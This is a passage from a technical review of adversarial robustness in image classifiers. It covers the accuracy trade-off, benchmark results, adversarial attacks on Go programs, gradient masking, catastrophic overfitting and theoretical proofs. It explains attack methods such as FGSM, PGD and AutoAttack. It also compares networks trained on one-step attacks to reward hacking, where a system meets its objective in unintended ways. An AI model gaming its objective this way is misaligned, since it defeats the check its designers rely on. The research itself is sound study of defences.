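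Networks are easier to make robust on nearly black-and-white images, because rounding each pixel to black or white erases small changes. Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a step removes the need for extra data in a two-valued version of their model. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3 per cent accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but this result is a poor guide to robustness on photographs.

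The extra examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for the same model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and then tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary network, used it to label 500,000 further images, and trained a second network adversarially on everything. The second network reached 62.5 per cent robust accuracy and 89.7 per cent clean accuracy. Ordinary training on the enlarged collection gave 96.4 per cent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, so the extra images improved robustness only with the worst-case objective. In a similar experiment, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled images gave more than 95 per cent of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave.

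### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Mądry and colleagues' network was about eight percentage points less accurate on clean inputs than the same design trained normally, which scored 95.2 per cent. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that some loss of this kind may be inevitable, and built a small classification problem where it is.

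The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95 per cent of cases and $-y$ in the rest. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each a random number with mean $0.04y$ and variance 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.6 per cent of the time. The average of all the weak features also has mean $0.04y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.997 per cent of the time.

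An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.08 can move each weak feature towards the wrong class. This changes the mean of their average from $0.04y$ to $-0.04y$, so the rule that was almost always right becomes almost always wrong. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so the shift barely changes it, and a rule that uses it alone still scores 95 per cent.

No classifier avoids this trade-off. After the shift, the weak features of a positive example look like those of an ordinary negative one. An attacked positive example whose strong feature is +1 therefore looks the same as an unattacked negative example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with high clean accuracy must label the second kind negative, so it mislabels the first kind, which is 19 times as common (95 per cent against 5). Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of $\delta$ has a robust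 accuracy of at most $19\delta$, so at 99 per cent clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19 per cent.

The proof needs the strong feature to be imperfect and the budget to be large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's. It also needs the data to contain nothing else that settles the label. Together these assumptions mean that no classifier is both robust and highly accurate, even with unlimited data, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged. The dispute is over whether photographs are like this. (Whether they contain predictive patterns as fragile as the weak features is a separate question, which later experiments took up.)

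Yang and colleagues argued that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In CIFAR-10, every test image is at least 0.22, in the maximum norm, from any training image of another class, while adversarial changes are usually limited to 0.031. They proved that whenever classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate under any change up to $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class, which works because a change of up to $r$ leaves the input within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other.

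The proof is sound, but the measured distances between sampled images are weaker evidence than they look, because they do not show whether the classes overlap. A data set drawn from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would easily pass the same test, even though no classifier for that problem is both robust and accurate. With 10,000 noisy features, two examples almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over fifty times the 0.08 by which the attacker can change each one. Yang and colleagues noted that their result does not imply perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

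People are a better counterexample, since they read photographs correctly and barely notice changes of this size. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) start from this point in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* and attribute the trade-off to limited data. Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + 0.1x_2$, and the training data contain no information about either weight. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to 0. Now add one correctly labelled example, $x = (1, 1)$, with the answer 1.1. The smallest weights that fit it are both 0.55. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.45, but the error in the second rises from 0.1 to 0.45. If $x_2$ varies much more than $x_1$ in real data, the extra example makes the predictions worse, even though its label is correct. Adversarial training can have the same effect, because it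 adds millions of correctly labelled examples.

On this account, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training should shrink as the data grow, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few and reduced it when they were many, a pattern clearest on MNIST. The two results have not been reconciled, but other evidence also suggests that part of the loss comes from the training method. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the self-training procedure of Carmon and colleagues eliminates the loss in linear regression without noise. Yang and colleagues added dropout to one form of adversarial training, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.58 to 52.32 per cent and slightly improved clean accuracy.

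The trade-off may also depend on the network's design. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) traces part of it to the last layer, which usually scores each class by a weighted sum of its inputs. A layer that instead scores each class by the distance from its input to the centre of that class is less sensitive to small changes in the input. This makes the network harder to fool but worse at telling similar classes apart.

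### Where the numbers stand in 2026

Measured robust accuracy is reliable only if the attack used to measure it is strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD can fail for trivial reasons. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computed gradient becomes zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. The paper introduced AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the network's decision, and a random search that doesn't use gradients. In tests on more than 50 published defences, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of nearly all of them, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 points.

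RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its ranking and excludes designs that tend to defeat attacks without being more robust, such as networks with random components or zero gradients. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. The attacks differ between rows, so the early figures somewhat overstate the networks' robustness.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
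|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.7% | 62.5% | best of several |
| Top of the ranking in 2021 (Croce and colleagues) | 92.23% | 66.58% | AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| Top of the ranking in July 2026 (Bunzel) | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

The latest record dates from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer network in the ranking. VanillaBench compares 186 defended models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With the Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10, the gap was 3.5 points. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. Excluding them reduces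 the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and hardly changes the others. The largest advantage of any defended network over its match was 0.4 points. These results cover only current methods, so they don't establish whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable. CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so its large gap fits the limited-data account, but its finer distinctions between classes could also explain it.

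More computing power alone is unlikely to close the remaining distance. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted the loss with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is here the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images, and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than their largest run. A forecast that far beyond the data is only a rough guide, and a better training method would change it.

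The test itself may partly explain the predicted ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong. By their criteria, 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class, and some clearly showed a different one. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, they would average 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people from the same laboratory are a small sample, but each scored at least 21 points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. So attacks within the usual budget do not always preserve the right answer, and some of the failures that RobustBench counts are not brittleness. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

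### Worst cases in the game of Go

The same gap between average and worst case appears outside image recognition. The strongest programs for the board game Go learn mostly by playing against themselves, so they are trained to win the kinds of games that such programs play. Starting in 2022, researchers trained opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of a leading program that played far better than any human. The opponents won most of their games against it, even though amateurs could beat them. In the best-known strategy, the attacker lets the program build a large ring of connected stones and slowly surrounds the ring. The program rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A strong amateur learned the strategy and used it to win without a computer's help.

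Developers then added such positions to the program's training. Other researchers alternated several rounds of attack and retraining, or replaced the type of network. The modified programs resisted the attacks they had trained on much better, but newly trained opponents still beat them, sometimes with variations on the same ring.

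## How linear trained networks are

The success of adversarial training did not settle whether linearity causes adversarial examples. From 2018 onwards, researchers measured networks' responses directly. Interpreting their results requires separating how steeply the loss rises near an image from how straight the rise is, because the word "linear" is often used loosely for both.

### Steepness and image size

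Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how much damage the input gradient alone predicts. Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x L$. On the straight-line approximation, the FGSM change does the most damage within a maximum-norm budget, and it raises the loss by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

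To first order, a small change $\delta$ to the input raises the loss by $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the change can have Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, the loss rises most when the change points along the gradient, and the rise is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. For any norm used to limit the change, the largest rise is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $g$, which is the largest value of $g \cdot \delta$ that a change of size 1 can produce.

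For a linear score, this is the sum $\varepsilon m n$ that Goodfellow and colleagues had found, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. They concluded that the damage grows in proportion to $n$, which is true if $m$ stays fixed. But developers normally start training from random weights that are smaller when a unit has more inputs, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Much larger weights would make signals grow from layer to layer, and much smaller ones would make them die out. With $m = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the damage becomes

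$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot n = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

At a budget of 8/255, this gives about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image ($n = 3{,}072$) and 12.2 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels ($n = 150{,}528$). The photograph has 49 times as many inputs, but its value is only seven times as large.

With random weights of this size, the terms of the score mostly cancel, so the score stays roughly the same size however large the image is. The terms of the attack all add up, so a larger image helps the attacker. This answers Tanay and Griffin's objection that the score may also grow with the number of pixels, which would remove that advantage.

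Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for a wide class of ReLU networks, but only with random starting weights. To test whether it holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained separate networks on each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. After ordinary training, the gradient norm $\|g\|_1$ still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and networks trained on larger images were easier to attack. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

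Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, by contrast, were no easier to attack than the small ones. Regularisation probably explains the difference. Training a support vector machine finds the smallest weights that separate the classes. If several copies replace one pixel, training splits that pixel's weight equally among them, so the total size of the weights stays the same and an attack does no more damage. Ordinary network training doesn't shrink the weights as strongly.

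The same team also tested how well the size of the gradient predicts vulnerability to real attacks. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or PGD, each at several strengths. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable to a multi-step attack, regardless of training method. This is good evidence that gradient size matters, but the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.5 per cent of its range, less than a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A function has less room to curve over such a short distance, so the gradient may be a worse guide to larger attacks.

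### Penalising the gradient

If steepness does the damage, a penalty on the gradient should protect a network that never trains on an attacked image. It should even resemble training on FGSM examples, because the average of the clean and attacked losses is, to first order,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_1 .$$

Such penalties had worked poorly on large data sets until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, applied one to a Swin Transformer, a modern type of image network. On ImageNet, the network reached 51.6 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1 per cent for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Clean accuracy was about 77 per cent for both robust networks and 84 per cent for the ordinary one.

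Earlier failures of gradient penalties seem to have come partly from ReLUs. Reducing a gradient penalty requires computing how the gradient itself changes, and a ReLU's gradient jumps at zero. In a 50-layer network with ReLUs, the penalty gave only 6.8 per cent robust accuracy. With a smooth replacement for the ReLUs, it gave 30.0 per cent, close to the 32.6 per cent that adversarial training achieved with the same replacement.

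The penalty made the loss both less steep and straighter, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of steepness. The average Euclidean norm of the gradient fell from 28.7 to 0.31. Average curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves, fell from about a million to less than 1. Both quantities vary enormously from image to image. Adversarial training produced nearly the same averages at the original images. Further along the attack direction, the penalised network's loss curved more sharply than the adversarially trained network's, which may account for the remaining gap in robust accuracy.

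### Measuring how straight the loss is

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured straightness by the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\,\big| .$$

If the loss is exactly linear within the budget, $\gamma$ is zero. The measure limits the damage an attack can do. For any allowed $\delta$, add and subtract $g \cdot \delta$:

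$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) = g\cdot\delta + \big[L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\big].$$

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and the bracket can never be larger than $\gamma$. Hence

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |g\cdot\delta| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x).$$

The loss changes by at most the amount the gradient predicts plus the departure from linearity. A network is safe at $x$ if its loss there is low and both terms are small.

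On the linear explanation, one might expect robust networks to be less linear than vulnerable ones. Qin and colleagues found the opposite when they trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with different numbers of steps, at a budget of 8/255. They measured $\gamma$ on the training images and accuracy on the test images:

| PGD steps in training | Departure from linearity, $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
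|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

They then penalised non-linearity directly by adding $\gamma$ and the gradient term to the ordinary loss. The penalty still requires a search for the worst $\delta$, but a short search is enough. On ImageNet at 4/255, training with two search steps took 7 hours and gave 47.0 per cent robust accuracy, while adversarial training with 30 steps took 36 hours and gave 39.7 per cent. At 16/255, both methods had only about 6 per cent robust accuracy.

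On CIFAR-10, a penalty on $\gamma$ alone gave 44.5 per cent robust accuracy, although nothing in the objective explicitly penalised a steep gradient. Qin and colleagues proved that, under some approximations, a small $\gamma$ also limits the gradient term. There is a simpler way to see this. Cross-entropy cannot be negative. If a change $\delta$ raises a nearly straight loss, the opposite change lowers it by nearly as much, and the loss has little room to fall when it is already close to zero. In symbols,

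$$0 \le L(x-\delta) \le L(x) - g\cdot\delta + \gamma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g\cdot\delta \le L(x) + \gamma .$$

Suppose an image has a loss of 0.1 and $\gamma$ is also 0.1. The gradient term is then at most 0.2 and the attacked loss at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the network still gives the correct class a probability of at least 67 per cent. If the network classifies an image confidently and correctly, and the loss is linear around that image, then the loss must also be nearly flat there.

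Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had found the same pattern by measuring curvature. When they trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the training set, its curvature near test images fell sharply. Before the extra training, the network's accuracy at 4/255 was 38.0 per cent under FGSM and 0.2 per cent under 20-step PGD. Afterwards, it was 61.0 per cent under FGSM and 56.9 per cent under PGD. The network had become much harder to fool, but FGSM, the simplest attack, now worked almost as well as the more elaborate PGD.

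They also trained networks with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples. One reached 36.3 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Lower curvature therefore seems to be part of what makes adversarially trained networks robust.

### When training defeats its own attack

The zeros in the first two rows of Qin and colleagues' results come from a failure that researchers had seen before. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that a network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6 per cent of clean images but 86 to 89 per cent of FGSM-altered ones. Since the attack improved accuracy, it was clearly not finding the worst change. The paper called this effect label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change.

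Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a network trained on one-step attacks can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change to an image raises the loss much, or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that the gradient points towards harmless changes. They compared the second to reward hacking, where a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

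They found the second solution in a large ImageNet network. The cosine of the angle between the changes made by one-step and multi-step attacks is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the one trained on one-step attacks. This training also raised the average gradient norm from 0.10 to 0.17, so the one-step attack was not failing because the loss was flat. The trained network misclassified 36.3 per cent of images altered to fool a different, ordinarily trained network, compared with 26.6 per cent of images altered by one-step attacks computed on the trained network itself.

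Gradient obfuscation, or gradient masking, means that adversarial examples still exist but the gradient is a poor guide to them. Sharp curvature can cause it, and so can vanishing gradients, which Croce and Hein produced by scaling a network's scores.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called the sudden onset of this failure during training "catastrophic overfitting". Plain FGSM training gave their CIFAR-10 network 85.2 per cent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy at 8/255. Starting the step from a random point within the budget raised robust accuracy to 44.0 per cent, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.1 per cent, but a step of twice the budget returned it to zero.

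Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed the collapse as it happened. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. For 22 epochs or so, FGSM training worked. Then, within about one epoch:

- accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero;
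- accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent;
- gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that random starts help mainly by making the changes smaller on average, which keeps them where the straight-line approximation is still good. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training attacks more varied. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 45.6 per cent with random starts. Even with random starts, the collapse returned at a budget of 10/255, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that random starts only delayed it from about the 20th epoch to the 70th.

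Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a shallow network, with a single layer of four filters (small patterns of weights applied at every position in the image). One filter had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies fine noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not find individual filters that were responsible, so they added a penalty on misaligned gradients to FGSM training instead. On CIFAR-10 this prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower. They also trained successfully with two-step PGD at 8/255, where Qin and colleagues had got zero, so the details of the attack matter as well as the number of steps.

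### What causes the collapse

These experiments show that the collapse comes with a loss of linearity and that preserving linearity prevents it. They don't explain why training moves from a robust solution to a masked one. *SORA* (2026) reviews fixes that include random noise, adaptive step sizes and penalties on the network, many of which work but don't explain this change either.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a small trigger pattern. They argue that the one-step changes contain patterns that differ by class, and that the network learns to predict the label from these patterns. After a collapse, their networks classified attacked training images at least as well as clean ones, as this account predicts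 and label leaking had suggested. They then added a training term that pushed each change away from the average for its class. With one method, accuracy under ten-step PGD at the end of training was 34.0 per cent instead of zero, though under AutoAttack it was only 14.8 per cent. If they are right, catastrophic overfitting is a case of shortcut learning in which the training attack supplies the cue.

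Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the weights rather than the attack, saving a network every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The robust accuracy of a network using a running average of the weights stayed between 44 and 46 per cent throughout.

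Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5 per cent, but robust accuracy lost 69 to 77 per cent of its value. The collapsed network's training loss was no lower than the averaged network's. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so nothing corrects the drift.

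This is direct evidence that training cannot detect the collapse, but weaker evidence that drift alone causes it. The running average changes slowly by design. After 100 batches, about 95 per cent of it still comes from earlier weights, so it would stay robust through a sudden collapse whatever the cause. In 7 of 11 other collapses, the average remained robust until training ended, which is better evidence that drift alone is the cause. But Pan also reports that in plain FGSM training the weights drift in a persistent direction and eventually carry the average along. Something must be pushing the weights that way, and it may be the patterns that Zhao and colleagues describe.

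Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. A modified one-step method that had collapsed in half of its runs did not collapse in any of four runs with this safeguard. Those four runs averaged 50.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, matching the best multi-step method in the comparison. Only one of them needed a reset, however, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The remedy fails for plain FGSM training because the averaged weights are no longer robust in that case.

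### Were the networks too linear?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented their results as the reverse of the claim that networks are "too linear". Part of the disagreement arises because Goodfellow and colleagues were describing the scores, whereas the later measurements concern the loss. In the earlier logistic regression example, the score is exactly linear, and the attack lowers the correct class's score from 1.5 to −0.43. The loss rises by 0.73, from 0.20 to 0.93, but extrapolating from its gradient at the original image gives a rise of only 0.35. By Qin and colleagues' measure, this linear classifier has a markedly non-linear loss. FGSM still finds the worst change, because the loss gradient changes in length but keeps the same direction.

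The rest of the disagreement disappears once steepness and straightness are separate quantities. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the network changes its answer. If the slope in some direction is $s$ and the curvature is $\nu$, the distance $r$ to the wrong answer satisfies

$$s\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2 = c .$$

With $c = 1$, $s = 1$ and no curvature, the distance is 1. Doubling the slope halves it to 0.5, even though the loss is still linear. Keeping the slope at 1 and adding a curvature of 4 also halves it. A steep slope therefore shortens the distance whether or not the loss is linear, and upward curvature shortens it further. Linearity makes the worst change easy to find, because a single gradient is enough to locate it.

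Measured accuracies fit this account. The budgets below differ, so only the comparison within each row is exact.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under multi-step attack | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 3s and 7s | 1% | no lower, since FGSM is optimal | 0.25 | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 38.0% | 0.2% | 4/255 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
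| The same network after adversarial training | 61.0% | 56.9% | 4/255 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 network after catastrophic overfitting | 86.7% | 0.0% | 8/255 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |

The gap between the two accuracies shows how poorly a single gradient guides an attack, while accuracy under the multi-step attack shows how vulnerable the network is. Linearity by itself predicts little about robustness. Logistic regression is linear and vulnerable, the collapsed network is highly non-linear and vulnerable, and the adversarially trained network is nearly linear and much more robust. The ordinary network is also far from linear at this budget, because FGSM missed more than a third of the images whose predicted class a multi-step attack could change.

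Goodfellow and colleagues were right that many small changes add up along the gradient, but the prediction that less linear networks would resist attack holds only if the non-linearity flattens the response, as in their RBF units. Whatever makes the slope steep is therefore also part of the cause of vulnerability. Random starting weights contribute, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the last few points of clean accuracy came with a large increase in the gradients. As training went on, those gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, so a network can seem more robust on its training data while becoming easier to attack on new images.

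## Proofs that high-dimensional networks can be fooled

Measuring the slope and curvature of particular networks cannot show whether better training could remove adversarial examples or whether they are unavoidable when inputs have thousands of pixels. From 2018 onwards, theorists tried to prove an answer. Their answers differ mainly because they made different assumptions about the data, the network and the training.

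### Concentration of measure

In 2018, Gilmer et al., Shafahi et al. and Mahloujifar et al. argued that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, whatever the classifier. They relied on concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small.

The reason can be seen on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to $d$, so if the point is chosen at random on the surface, each coordinate has a typical size of 1 and, for large $d$, closely follows the standard bell curve. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions the sphere's radius is about 55. Yet the first coordinate of a random point lies between −3 and 3 in 99.7 per cent of cases. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a narrow band around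 the equator, where that coordinate is zero. By symmetry, the same is true of an equator in any direction.

Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the surface and that its errors form a cap, the points whose first coordinate is above 2.33. A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so its nearest error is about 2.33 away, or 4 per cent of the radius. A step of 4.65 reaches the cap from 99 per cent of all points. Spreading the errors out differently does not help. By the isoperimetric inequality, a cap has fewer points near it than any other set of the same size. If errors cover a share $\mu$ of the sphere, the share of points within a distance $r$ of an error is therefore at least about

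$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + r\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the bell curve below $z$. To keep the nearest error 10 away from a typical point, less than a fifth of the radius, the error rate would have to fall to about $10^{-23}$. Larger images make matters worse. With the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet photograph, the step of 4.65 is only 1.2 per cent of the radius.

The weak point is the assumption that the data cover the sphere evenly. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions. A sphere in 20 dimensions has a radius of 4.5. A step of 4.65 is longer than that, so the bound no longer rules out a robust classifier. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) cites a later proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a small part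 of the space. Photographs seem to meet that condition, and human vision suggests that a robust classifier for them exists.

Even where the argument applies, it shows only that errors lie nearby. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that the argument does not explain why an attack as simple as FGSM finds them. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds a general theory on the distinction between whether a failure is nearby and whether a given procedure can reach it.

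### Networks with random weights

Theorems about untrained networks do explain why the search is easy. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units,

$$f(x) = \frac{s_1\,h(w_1\cdot x) + \dots + s_k\,h(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $h$ is the activation function, each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random, and each $w_i$ is a random vector of length about 1. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. For an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, three facts hold with high probability, up to constant and logarithmic factors:

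- The output is about 1 in size, because most of the random terms cancel.
- The gradient has a length of about 1.
- Moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the gradient by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Moving the input a distance of 2 or 3 along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output towards zero, therefore changes the output by 2 or 3 and flips its sign. One step is enough because the gradient hardly changes along the way. An input of 3,072 numbers has a length of 55, so the step is about 5 per cent of the input's length.

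The gradient is large compared with the output because random weights are almost at right angles to any given input. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) builds on the same fact, which also underlies the growth of vulnerability with the square root of image size.

ReLUs complicate the proof because their slope jumps at zero. But a typical step of length 1 changes each unit's input, which is about 1 in size, by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 3,072 dimensions, such a step switches fewer than one unit in a hundred on or off, so the gradient stays nearly the same. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues also replaced the gradient with a single direction that works for almost any input.

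Their proof for ReLUs requires more units than input dimensions, but fewer than exponentially many. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit and allowed a much wider range of activation functions. They only had to prove that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction. Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to networks with several layers, provided the depth stays fixed as the width grows. Some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network that is deep enough computes an almost constant function, and no small change to the input can flip the sign of its output.

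Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation, and the theorems do confirm it for networks at the start of training. But a random network has not learned a task, so a flipped output does not count as a mistake. Training also changes the weights, and ordinary trained networks are far from linear within the usual perturbation budgets. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear during training.

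### Training that settles on fragile solutions

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved a result about trained networks. They considered ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by making all its weights larger. The weights then grow without limit, while their proportions settle. Earlier work had shown that the proportions approach a stationary point of the problem

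$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that } y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example,}$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1. Roughly, training prefers the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. For a linear classifier, that means the widest possible gap between the classes, which is also the most robust choice. One might expect the same of a network.

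A small example from Vardi and colleagues shows why it fails. The training set has $d$ examples at right angles to one another, each of length $\sqrt{d}$, half of them positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one unit per example, classify every example correctly. The distances below are for $d = 10{,}000$, so each example has length 100.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
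| Weights of the unit for example $x_j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Constant added to the unit's input | −1 | 0 |
| Unit's input at its own example | 1 | 1 |
| Unit's input at every other example | −1 | 0 |
| Distance needed to flip an answer | at least 50 | less than 3 |

The second network has smaller weights, so it scores better on the training criterion than the first. But all its other units are exactly at the point where they switch on. An attacker can exploit this by adding a little of every negative example to a positive example. Each of the 5,000 negative units contributes −0.0004, for a total of −2, which changes the output from 1 to −1. In the first network, the same change leaves the negative units switched off.

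The theorem covers any training set whose examples are nearly at right angles to each other and not too numerous, with a fair share in each class. Whatever the network's width, a single change flips its classification of every training example when added to one class and subtracted from the other. This change depends only on the training data, so it transfers to every network of this type that training might produce. With $m$ examples, its length is at most about $\sqrt{d/m}$, while a network exists that withstands changes of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

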